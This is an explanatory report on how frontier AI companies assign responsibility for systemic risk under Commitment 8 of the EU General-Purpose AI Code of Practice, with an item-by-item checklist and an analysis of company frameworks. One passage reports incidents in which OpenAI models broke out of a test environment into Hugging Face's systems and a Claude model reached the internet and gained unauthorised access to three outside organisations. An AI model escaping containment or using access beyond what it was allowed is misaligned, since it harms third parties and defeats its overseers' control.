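# How AI companies assign responsibility for systemic risk, measured against the EU Code of Practice

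## The Code, the companies it binds and the governance terms it uses

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers of AI models can comply with part of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Independent experts drafted it in a process run by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns the small group of companies whose models carry what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models.

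Most of the safety chapter is about models, including how to test them and protect them from theft. Commitment 8 is about the company itself. It covers who is responsible for systemic risk, whether those people have the resources to do the job, and whether staff can raise concerns about risks without being punished.

### A binding duty and a voluntary Code

Article 55 of the Act requires a company that offers a model with systemic risk in the EU to evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. The company must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and the hardware behind it. Whether these duties apply depends roughly on how much computation went into training the model. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gives the threshold as more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single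 arithmetic steps), though the AI Office can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it.

The Code turns Article 55's short phrase "assess and mitigate" into procedures and job descriptions, including roles for boards, risk officers and internal auditors, which Article 55 does not mention. Companies must comply with Article 55, but signing the Code is voluntary because it is only one way to do so. A company that declines to sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Under the Code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the Act.

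The main benefit of signing the Code is a predictable examination. Under its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission mainly checks whether signatories follow the Code. A company that has not signed must explain its own measures, for instance by comparing them with the Code's and accounting for the gaps, and can expect more requests for information. The Act also requires the Commission to take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine. The Code is therefore a benchmark even for companies that rejected it, although they can still argue that a quite different governance structure works equally well.

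The Commission cannot fine a company for breaching Commitment 8 itself. To impose a fine, it would have to find a breach of the Act, most plausibly of the duty to assess and mitigate risk, and treat weak governance as part of the evidence. It has not yet brought such a case.

### Who signed

METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the safety chapter. xAI signed only that chapter, not the ones on transparency and copyright. Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral were also on the list of signatories that the Commission published at the start of August 2025, along with IBM, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and several small European firms. Signing has little practical effect on safety for most of the small firms, because they have no model with systemic risk. No Chinese developer was on that first list, but Article 55 still applies to any that offer a sufficiently large model in the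 EU.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Because Meta never promised to have the arrangements in Commitment 8, it would not be breaking a promise if it lacked them, but it still has to show the Commission that whatever it has instead is adequate.

### Dates and powers

The Act's duties and the power to enforce them began a year apart. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives the sequence:

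- From 2 August 2025, a newly released general-purpose model has to comply with the Act.
- From 2 August 2026, the Commission can enforce the rules.
- By 2 August 2027, providers have to bring models released before August 2025 into line.

A company that fell short in the first year was therefore breaching a legal duty, but the Commission could not yet fine it. The EU has since delayed other parts of the Act. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. Those rules cover uses such as hiring and exam grading. The start of enforcement for general-purpose models did not change.

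The Commission now has four main tools. It can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model itself and require access to do so (Article 92), order a company to change its practices or take a model off the market (Article 93), and impose fines (Article 101). Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest developers, the 3% limit applies. The Commission can also fine a company just for failing to answer a request for information.

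The staff behind these powers is small. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* counted 40 people working on AI safety in June 2026, and Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models has 36. The staff can consult a Scientific Panel of 60 outside experts, whose appointment the Commission announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

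The capacity to check providers' claims matters a good deal for Commitment 8. An evaluator with access to a model can test a claim about its capabilities, but to check a claim that the board reviews risk every quarter, someone has to read the minutes or interview the directors. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised an open letter in which three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, complained that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check. Their examples were computing power and test results, but the complaint applies at least as well to governance.

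### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office took its first formal step on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, by sending out letters titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, described supervision before the letters as very cooperative.

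Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, confirmed the requests two days later in an interview, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She did not name the recipients. Some developers of the most advanced models had received questions, she said, but not all, because the Commission had already been in close contact with certain companies. The safety questions dealt with:

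- protection of models against theft, whether by people or by an AI;
- the access that companies give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how companies monitor the use of a model after release.

Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and after that the company risks a fine.

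In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported a second incident from that summer, in which a Claude model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), drawing on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. According to a spokesperson whose account Uuk relayed, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response.

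*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. But the Commission's spokesperson said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Such a case would face a dispute about the Act's scope. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources disagreed, saying the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The outcome also matters for governance, because many of the decisions that Commitment 8 is meant to assign to someone arise before a model is on the market.

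None of the topics the Commission has made public is about who in a company is responsible for risk. The additional Article 55 questions may well cover this, and the question about changed practices is closely related. But there is no official interpretation of Commitment 8 yet, so outsiders have to assess a company's arrangements using the Code's text and the companies' own documents.

### What a framework is

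The main such document is the company's framework, its written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework and Google the Frontier Safety Framework. A typical framework defines levels of dangerous capability, such as real help to someone trying to build a biological weapon, and ties each level to safeguards that must be in place before the company goes further. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary, the Code also requires a framework to set when evaluations take place, estimate when models will pass the highest level reached so far, explain how outside advice affects decisions, and assign responsibility for managing systemic risk. The company must review the framework at least once a year.

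A signatory must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of confirming it, but has to publish only a summary, and only so far as publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The version on a company's website can therefore differ from the one the AI Office receives, and an arrangement's absence from the website is weak evidence that it does not exist. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further on publication. METR notes that it requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to one million dollars per violation if they do not follow it.

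### Management bodies and the three lines

The Code draws on European company and banking law for its vocabulary on responsibility. In that law, "management body" means the people who direct a company, whether they run the business (the executive function) or oversee those who do (the supervisory function). German companies divide these functions between two boards with separate members. The *Vorstand* manages the company, and the *Aufsichtsrat* appoints and supervises the *Vorstand*.

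A US company has a single board of directors, which performs the supervisory function, in practice largely through its committees and outside directors, who hold no job in the company. The chief executive and other senior officers perform the executive function. The two groups overlap, since the chief executive usually sits on the board and sometimes chairs it, so a person's function depends on the capacity in which they act. For example, a committee of outside directors is supervising when it questions the chief executive about a model's risks, but a committee of executives is not, even if its name includes "board" or "council". Corporate groups are more complicated because the company that builds the models may have a parent with its own directors, as Google does in Alphabet.

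The other borrowed idea is the "three lines" model, which banks and auditors use to divide up work on risk. The first line is the people who run the business, who own the risks their decisions create. The second line is risk managers and compliance officers, who set limits, advise and challenge the first line, and should not depend on the business's profits. The third line is internal audit, which examines whether the other two do their work and reports to the board rather than to the managers it audits.

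The collapse of Barings, a British bank, in 1995 illustrates why the lines need to be separate. Nick Leeson ran both the bank's futures trading in Singapore and the office that settled and recorded the trades, so the people whose records should have exposed his losses worked for him. In the summer of 1994, internal auditors warned that he could override the controls because he headed both sides, and they recommended splitting the jobs. Management did not do so, and nobody with authority over management made it act. Within months the hidden losses had passed £800 million, more than the bank's entire capital.

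The Code's four roles follow this pattern fairly closely. Ownership of systemic risk corresponds to the first line, support and monitoring to the second, and assurance to the third, while oversight belongs to the board or an independent body above them. The pattern fits AI companies less closely than banks. An AI company's safety team may design a model's safeguards, run the tests used to judge whether they are sufficient, and report to the head of research. A bank would probably count much of that work as first-line, even though the team's name suggests an independent check.

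## What the Code requires on responsibility, item by item

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) divides Commitment 8 into three Measures, on responsibility (8.1), resources (8.2) and risk culture (8.3). The exact English wording of these Measures matters because the Code is officially available only in English, according to the Future of Life Institute's web copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

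The closest thing to an official interpretation of Commitment 8 is the European Commission's research report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). It identifies Measure 8.1 as the part that most needs clarification. Its conclusions are recommendations, so they probably carry less weight than formal guidance from the AI Office, which signatories have agreed to follow when interpreting the Code.

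The table breaks the Code's text on responsibility into 19 checks. The first 16 come from Commitment 8, and the last three come from other parts of the Code, which determine what a company has to write down. The items in Commitment 8 are not equally binding. Every signatory has promised to carry out the duties. The four presumption items are arrangements that together count as meeting Measure 8.1. The examples illustrate a healthy risk culture and are optional.

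| No. | Check | Measure | Force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The company has clearly defined four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance | 8.1 | Duty |
| 2 | It has allocated them across the board, the executives, operational teams and any internal or external auditors | 8.1 | Duty, "as suitable" for the company |
| 3 | A board committee or independent body oversees risk management | 8.1 | Presumption |
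| 4 | Executives who run research or products own the risks and have delegated parts to operational managers | 8.1 | Presumption |
| 5 | An executive who does not run research or products supports and monitors risk management | 8.1 | Presumption |
| 6 | A specific person or committee gives the board assurance, with support from internal audit or an equivalent and, as appropriate, from outside | 8.1 | Presumption |
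| 7 | The management bodies oversee the allocation of resources to people in these roles | 8.2 | Duty |
| 8 | Those people have the staff, money, information and computing power that the risks call for | 8.2 | Duty |
| 9 | The company promotes a healthy risk culture and takes measures so that people in these roles approach risk in a reasoned and balanced way | 8.3 | Duty |
| 10 | Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the framework to staff | 8.3 | Example |
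| 11 | Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about risk | 8.3 | Example |
| 12 | Staff who assess or mitigate risk have suitable incentives and enough independence | 8.3 | Example |
| 13 | Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | 8.3 | Example |
| 14 | Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports | 8.3 | Example |
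| 15 | The company informs workers of its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find | 8.3 | Example |
| 16 | The company does not retaliate against people who report systemic risks | 8.3 | Example |
| 17 | The framework describes how the company allocates responsibility | 1.1 | Duty |
| 18 | The company can give the AI Office records of its processes and key decisions | 10.1 | Duty |
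| 19 | The company publishes a summary of its framework | 10.2 | Duty, where necessary to assess or mitigate risk |

### Duties and presumptions in Measure 8.1

Measure 8.1 begins with a duty to define responsibilities for systemic risk clearly, at all levels of the organisation. It lists four:

- oversight of the processes by which the company assesses and mitigates risk;
- ownership, which means managing the risks, those processes and the response to serious incidents;
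- support and monitoring of the processes;
- assurance to the board, or to another suitable independent body, about whether the processes are adequate.

The words "This includes" introduce the list, and the glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term requires. A company must therefore cover all four responsibilities, and it may add others.

The company must also allocate the roles across five levels: the board or another suitable independent body, the top executives, the relevant operational teams, internal assurance providers such as an audit department, and external ones such as third-party auditors. This part of the Measure does not match roles to levels, so on its wording alone, a company could give monitoring to an operational team.

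The presumption, which consists of checks 3 to 6, matches responsibilities to posts. In its examples, a head of research or head of product would own the risks and would have passed smaller responsibilities to the managers of particular research areas or products. A chief risk officer would monitor, and a chief audit executive would provide assurance.

The four arrangements together are sufficient for Measure 8.1, but none of them is necessary. Suppose a company has a board risk committee, a head of research who owns the risks and an internal audit department, but the executive who monitors risk also runs a product line. The company loses the presumption for the whole Measure, because the presumption requires all four arrangements, but it is not in breach for that reason alone. It now has to show directly that it has defined the roles clearly and allocated them to suit its structure, and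 the AI Office would probably concentrate on the monitoring role. If the company had assigned nobody to monitor risk, it would be in breach, because assigning that role is mandatory.

Other parts of the chapter also allow alternatives. Signatories recognise in the recitals that a company may reach equal or better safety by more efficient means, and that others should then consider adopting those means. Measure 10.1 requires a company to keep its justification when it relies on an innovative process to comply. A company that departs from the presumption should therefore be able to produce its reasons on request.

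The Code does not settle whether the AI Office can challenge the presumption when a company has all four arrangements on paper, though contrary evidence can often overcome a legal presumption. The presumption also applies only if the arrangements are "appropriate for the systemic risks", so a risk committee that never meets would be hard to defend.

### How much the qualifiers loosen the text

"Appropriate" is the most common qualifier in Commitment 8. Samwald and colleagues define it as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Measures are therefore judged against the risk, and a company cannot justify them just by pointing to its budget or usual practice. The recitals add that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The qualifier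 can therefore set a higher standard for developers of the most capable models. For example, a company whose models are well behind the frontier might reasonably do without outside assurance, but OpenAI would find that hard to justify after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

The allocation of roles has to be "suitable" for the company's governance structure and organisational complexity. A US company with a single board can therefore comply without adopting a German-style two-tier board, and a subsidiary can take account of its parent. The glossary does not define "suitable" or "independent" on its own. It defines only "independent external", which rules out financial, operational or management dependence on the company. A company can therefore argue that an internal safety council is a "suitable independent body", even if every member is an employee.

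In the list of five levels, "if available" applies to internal and external assurance providers. Since assurance is one of the four compulsory roles, the better reading is that a company with no auditors must give the role to someone else, not that it can skip assurance. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, similarly hold that a signatory must define, allocate and document responsibility for assurance, and that the results must reach the board, but that the company can choose how to source and structure the work. The principle of *effet utile*, which the Commission's report also applies, supports this reading. It favours interpretations that give a rule some practical effect, and a duty that companies could escape by not hiring auditors would have very little.

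Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and small mid-caps get lighter versions of three presumption items:

- One board member, instead of a committee, can have the main responsibility for oversight.
- At least one executive must support and monitor risk management, but the text does not repeat the ban on also running research or products.
- For assurance, it is enough that the board periodically assesses the company's processes, for instance by approving its yearly assessment of the framework.

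The Code's exceptions for smaller companies do not lighten its requirements on ownership. The EU defines SMEs as having fewer than 250 employees and small mid-caps as having fewer than 750, with financial ceilings for both, so the largest developers do not qualify. The drafters expected only about 5 to 15 companies to fall under the safety chapter. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, however, they cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. If the Commission does not raise the threshold, these exceptions could matter much more.

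Some of this vagueness may lessen as signatories apply the Code. They have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply it consistently, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

### The executive who monitors risk

Under the presumption in Commitment 8, the executive who supports and monitors risk management "must not also be responsible" for core business activities that may produce systemic risk, such as research and product development. This is the strictest wording in the commitment. It would allow the general counsel or finance chief to take the job, but not the head of product.

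The rule follows from the three lines model. Without the rule, a head of product who wants to launch on time would be checking her own decision. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applied the model to AI companies before the Code existed. It argued that the model could expose gaps in how companies cover risks and help the board oversee management.

The presumption also gives the monitoring executive the task of "conducting risk assessments", so it matters whom the evaluation team reports to. If the people who test models for dangerous capabilities report only to the head of research, the company will struggle to show that a different executive is responsible for assessing risk, regardless of job titles.

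Three invented companies show how far the rule reaches.

At the first company, the chief executive both owns systemic risk and monitors it. She can own it if she has delegated parts of it, because she is an executive responsible for research and products. For the same reason, she cannot monitor it, so the company fails check 5. The company could try to rely on a strong board committee with its own staff, but it would then have to explain why the board, which already has oversight, can also do the day-to-day monitoring. This is a weak position for a large developer, though a small firm might pass under the lighter rule.

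Appointing a chief risk officer who reports to her would satisfy check 5, even if she sets the officer's pay and can dismiss him. The prohibition applies to the monitoring executive's responsibilities, not his boss's. The Code addresses pressure from a boss only in an example under Measure 8.3, on incentives and independence (check 12).

The second company's chief scientist is also its risk officer. If she directs the research that produces new models, the company fails check 5, since research is one of the Code's examples. Having a deputy review her projects would not restore the presumption, because she would still hold both jobs. Adding a second monitoring executive might not help either. The text requires "at least one" monitor but applies the prohibition to "this member(s)", which suggests that everyone who shares the role must be free of the conflict. The company would do better to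 split the posts. If she kept only safety research, the answer would depend on whether that work also contributes to more capable models, as it often does at an AI company.

The third company relies on an advisory group of senior safety researchers and policy staff, none of them executives, to review test results and make recommendations to the chief executive. It also fails Check 5, because no member of the management body in its executive function has the role. But it has the best case of the three for meeting the duty in another way. Operational teams are one of the five levels it can allocate responsibility to, and the group may be more independent of product deadlines than many executives. The company's case would be stronger if the group could see all the results and take a disagreement to the board, but it is weak if the chief executive can ignore the group's advice without anyone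 else finding out.

Such cases can also depend on who counts as a member of the management body. The glossary requires this body to be a corporate organ appointed under national law. Yet one of the drafters' examples of a suitable monitor is a "Vice President, Safety & Security Framework", and many vice presidents don't belong to any such organ. The examples suggest that real authority matters more than formal committee membership. For a US company, a reasonable test is whether the person takes part in top-level decisions.

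### Resources and risk culture

Measure 8.2 requires that everyone with one of the four roles have resources appropriate to the risk. These must include human, financial and computational resources, and access to information and knowledge. The measure has no presumption and no lighter rules. A company that pays its safety staff generously but gives them too little computing power to test its models properly is not complying. The measure sets no minimum budget or headcount, so an outsider can usually establish only whether each kind of resource exists and, at best, whether it has grown along with the company's models.

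The company must also ensure that its "management bodies" oversee the allocation. Measure 8.1 repeatedly specifies the supervisory function, but this Measure does not, so on a literal reading, oversight by top executives could be enough. But those executives usually set the budgets, so a purposive reading, the kind the recitals favour, would involve the board.

Measure 8.3 combines a broad duty (check 9) with seven "examples of indicators" joined by "and/or", so no single indicator is compulsory. A company can skip staff surveys without breaking the Code, but one with none of the seven would have little evidence that it had kept its promise to promote a healthy culture. Two indicators depend on results, because surveys have to *find* that staff are comfortable raising concerns and staff have to *use* the reporting channels. A survey with bad findings therefore counts against the company on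 check 13, although running it may be a sign of good faith. The Code lists non-retaliation only as an example, but other laws can make it compulsory.

### What the company has to write down

Under Measure 1.1, a company's framework must describe how the company allocates responsibility for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The company must have confirmed the framework at least two weeks before it places the model on the EU market. A framework is confirmed once it has received the approvals that the company's own procedures require.

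Measure 1.1 also requires a high-level description of the company's processes and measures for risk assessment and mitigation. METR interprets this as covering Commitments 2 to 6, which would leave out resources (Measure 8.2) and risk culture (Measure 8.3). The glossary supports a wider reading because it defines risk mitigations to include governance measures under Commitments 1 and 7 to 10. Under that definition, a framework should also describe, at least briefly, how the company fulfils Measures 8.2 and 8.3.

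At least every 12 months after placing a model on the market, the company must assess whether it has followed its framework, including the allocation of responsibility, and record any departures and the reasons for them. For example, if the post of chief risk officer was vacant for six months, the company should record that in the assessment.

Measure 10.1 requires two kinds of records. The company must keep up-to-date documents on each model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations and its safety mitigations, and retain them for at least ten years after the model's release. None of these documents is about governance. The company must also keep track of the "processes, measures, and key decisions" in its risk assessment and mitigation, so that it can prove compliance when the AI Office asks. These records could include board minutes and release decisions. The company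 can compile them on request instead of keeping them in one place, and the ten-year rule does not clearly apply to them. Now that the AI Office is sending formal requests, a company that never recorded who approved a release will find it hard to reconstruct the decision.

The Code requires less disclosure to the public. Measure 10.2 requires the published summary of a model report to include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and mitigations, but it does not specify what the summary of a framework must contain. A company can remove sensitive commercial information, and it does not have to publish a framework summary if all its models are at least about as safe as a reference model whose risks are already considered acceptable. The Code does not require companies to tell the public who holds the four roles.

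### Changes since the third draft

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) was the last full draft before the final version. It contained 16 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk, which the drafters later reduced to ten. Commitment II.10 covered responsibility and had the same three parts as today: responsibilities across all levels of the organisation, resources for the people who hold them, and a healthy risk culture.

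The draft commitment covered "clearly defining and allocating" responsibilities, while the final one mentions only defining them. This matters little, because Measure 8.1 still requires allocation. The change to proportionality is more interesting. In the draft, both responsibilities and resources had to be proportionate to at least the company's complexity, its governance structure and the risks from its models. In the final text, complexity and structure affect only the allocation of roles, and resources must be appropriate for the risks. A developer with a simple organisation and a dangerous model therefore has slightly less room to argue for a small safety budget than under the draft.

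Protection against retaliation was a separate commitment in March and became one of the seven indicators in July. The chairs had also dropped key performance indicators by March and told readers not to expect any in the final version. This helps explain why Commitment 8 has no numerical targets.

Otherwise, the rules on who is responsible for risk seem to have changed little between the third draft and the final Code. METR listed a dozen differences between the two texts when it updated its example framework, and none was about responsibility for risk. The Code mentions a possible "cascading responsibility structure" below the executives who own risk. METR traced this phrase to a likely source, *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, which uses almost the same words.

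### What a complying passage could look like

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) contains text that any company can copy and adapt. METR warns that it may not fully comply with the Code and that it does not consider the document state-of-the-art. Section 6 of the November 2025 version nevertheless shows how specific a passage on responsibility can be. In summary:

- A board-level committee or other independent body oversees risk assessment. It meets at least quarterly, has enough expertise in risk, and takes serious concerns to the rest of the board without going through the chief executive.
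- The head of research or product owns the risks and manages the response to serious incidents. Operational managers are responsible for tracking specific risks.
- The chief risk officer, or a vice president of safety and security, supports and monitors the process and conducts risk assessments. This person does not run research or product development and does not own the risks.
- The head of internal audit provides assurance, is independent of the executives and reports directly to the board. The audit team can interview researchers, attend meetings and commission outside audits.

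If the description were true, it would satisfy checks 1 to 6 and check 17. It goes beyond the Code in several places, including the quarterly meetings and the route around the chief executive. METR leaves some job titles in square brackets for the company to fill in. A sentence such as "our leadership team shares responsibility for AI safety" would not fill them in, because it doesn't identify who owns a risk or who checks the owner.

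The section on resources is most useful on information, which the Code covers in only a few words. METR lists questions that people with risk responsibilities should be able to answer, including whether the company's internal models are far more capable than the public knows, whether a small group of employees could gain control of very powerful systems, and how much computing power goes to projects that are secret within the company. A monitoring executive who cannot get answers to these questions lacks a resource that Measure 8.2 requires, even if her team is large.

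A company should revise METR's template before adopting it. The template assigns oversight of resources to "our management", which is looser than the Code's "management bodies" and could describe a middle manager. It also has the company promise that its surveys will find staff comfortable raising concerns, which no company can guarantee. Finally, it requires the assurance function to approve updates to the framework. Auditors usually avoid approving what they will later examine, and *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) lists capture by senior management among the risks of internal audit. It would be safer if the auditors commented on updates and the board approved them.

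## What counts as evidence that a company meets the duties

The framework is the first document to collect, because Measure 1.1 requires it to describe how the company allocates responsibility. The AI Office receives it in full, but the public may see only a summary, so an outside assessor also needs board charters, whistleblower policies, documents written to comply with particular laws, replies to outside surveys, and accounts of what the company actually did. Nearly all of this material comes from the companies themselves, and some of it is much weaker evidence than it seems.

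### Frameworks and their public summaries

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 is the clearest example of a public summary. OpenAI describes it as the "publicly available summary" of its Safety & Security Framework, the document the Code requires. The same 20-page text also serves as OpenAI's framework under California's SB 53. The AI Office presumably has a fuller version that outsiders have not seen.

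The part on responsibility is one page long. OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that provides the models in the EU, is responsible for complying with the Code, and its board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of its Preparedness Framework for more detail on release decisions. The page does not identify who owns systemic risk, who monitors it or who gives the board assurance, though the full version might.

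An assessor has to read the summary and the Preparedness Framework together. When it announced the summary, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

Anthropic also has two documents. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, first published in December 2025, covers SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and may go beyond the law or differ from it, as Anthropic explained when it announced the framework. The compliance framework is probably the closest thing to an EU summary, though Anthropic did not call it one in that announcement.

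If only the voluntary policy gives an executive a certain role, Anthropic may well have the arrangement set out in Measure 8.1, but an assessor can't conclude from this that the framework Anthropic gave the AI Office describes the role (check 17). Because California can fine the company for breaking its own framework, promises in the legal document are more credible, but the company also has a reason to promise less there.

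xAI seems to use one document for both laws. xAI (2025) wrote its December 2025 framework to comply with SB 53, and in the June 2026 version xAI (2026) uses terms from the Code's safety chapter. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have frameworks but seem to have no separate summary for the EU. Mistral has published nothing comparable. It is missing from the twelve companies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, although it promised a framework at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies from a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, found none either. Mistral may still have given one to the AI Office.

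| Company | Framework in July 2025 | Later documents, up to December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025, updated March 2026); Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 to 3.3 (February to May 2026) |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026), alongside the Preparedness Framework |
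| Google | Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 | Versions 3.0 (September 2025) and 3.1 (April 2026) |
| xAI | Draft framework (February 2025) | Risk Management Framework (August 2025); Frontier AI Framework (December 2025 and June 2026) |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 (14 July 2025) | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (April 2026) |
| Microsoft | Own framework | No separate EU summary found |
| Amazon | Own framework | No separate EU summary found |
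| Mistral | None public | None public |

### Which version, and which words

Newer versions of a company's safety framework are not always more informative. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) compares successive texts from Google and xAI. Version 2.0 of Google's framework named three internal councils that could review its plans, and version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". xAI's February draft stated what the company "would" do, while the August text often used "may" instead. A company might have tightened its internal practice while simplifying the public text, but outsiders cannot tell unless it explains the changes.

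Measure 1.3 of the Code requires each framework update to include a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. The AI Office receives the changelog, but the public might not. Anthropic publishes its old versions and, for most updates, a marked-up comparison. OpenAI promises to publish a changelog within 30 days of any material update to its governance framework. For other companies, an assessor should save a dated copy of every version.

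Outdated versions of a company's framework can also distort an assessment. The 2026 Index partly relies on version 2.0 to describe Google's governance, although it lists version 3.1 as the current framework. The councils may still exist, but version 2.0 is weak evidence that they have the same powers in December 2026, because Google has replaced it twice.

A statement in a company's framework is very weak evidence if it does little more than repeat the Code. According to the Future of Life Institute, version 3.1 of Google's framework describes responsibilities as "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", which closely follows the wording of Measure 8.1. This shows that Google knows about the duty, but an assessor needs to know which person or committee does what. A useful test is whether an employee could tell from the passage whom to call about a dangerous test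 result.

### Charters, policies and survey replies

A board charter sets out a committee's tasks, members and powers. It is good evidence that a committee has authority over a subject, especially if it mentions AI safety or the framework by name. A general reference to "risk" is weaker evidence, since audit committees at listed companies have long dealt with financial and legal risk. Charters matter most for Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, whose frameworks for AI models may leave out controls shared across the whole group. A charter cannot show how often the directors discussed a model or whether they ever changed a decision.

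Whistleblower policies are often separate from the framework too. In March 2026, Anthropic posted an updated policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a month after staff received it. An assessor should check who such a policy covers, what they can report and when it took effect. An ordinary policy on fraud or harassment may not cover a researcher who thinks a safety test was inadequate.

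A survey can prompt a company to share documents that it has not published itself. For its 2026 Index, the Future of Life Institute sent companies 35 questions, many of them about whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied. Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered for earlier editions. Google DeepMind used the survey to share its internal whistleblowing policy, which its framework does not mention. A company's description of its own practice is harder to rely on, because the institute assumes that the answers are truthful and cannot verify them, and companies know that their answers will affect their grades.

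### Accounts of what a company did

The strongest evidence describes a specific event. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and concluded that the model had reached a high level of dangerous capability. This shows that the group worked on at least one release, but not what happens when the group objects and the company's leaders disagree.

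Admissions are even more useful, because a company has little reason to invent them. Anthropic (2026) still has online its October 2024 review of how well it followed the first version of its policy. The review found that one round of tests finished three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk.

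The review suggests that somebody at Anthropic was comparing the company's conduct with its policy. But Anthropic chose what to examine and judged how serious the lapses were. It also responded to the late tests partly by extending the testing interval from three months to six, so the next round could take longer and still comply.

Accounts from journalists, courts, former employees and regulators can contradict a company's own, but they mostly concern failures, because a risk committee that works well rarely makes news. An assessor who relied on them alone would underrate companies, especially those that attract the most reporting.

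Practice can fall short of a clear written promise. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a public report on tests, despite having committed to share evaluation results. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers found a persistent gap between companies' published governance frameworks and their actual safety practices. The 2026 edition calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. However, that finding is based on comparing leaders' public messages with their commercial conduct and their positions on legislation. It is a reason for caution about these companies' promises, but not evidence that a particular committee or risk officer is missing.

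### SaferAI's scores

In a study at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. The governance area covers decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, culture and transparency.

Each criterion gets a score from 0% (the framework does not mention it) to 100% (an exemplary commitment). Wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency. SaferAI published its reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so an assessor can look up the passage behind a score and dispute the score.

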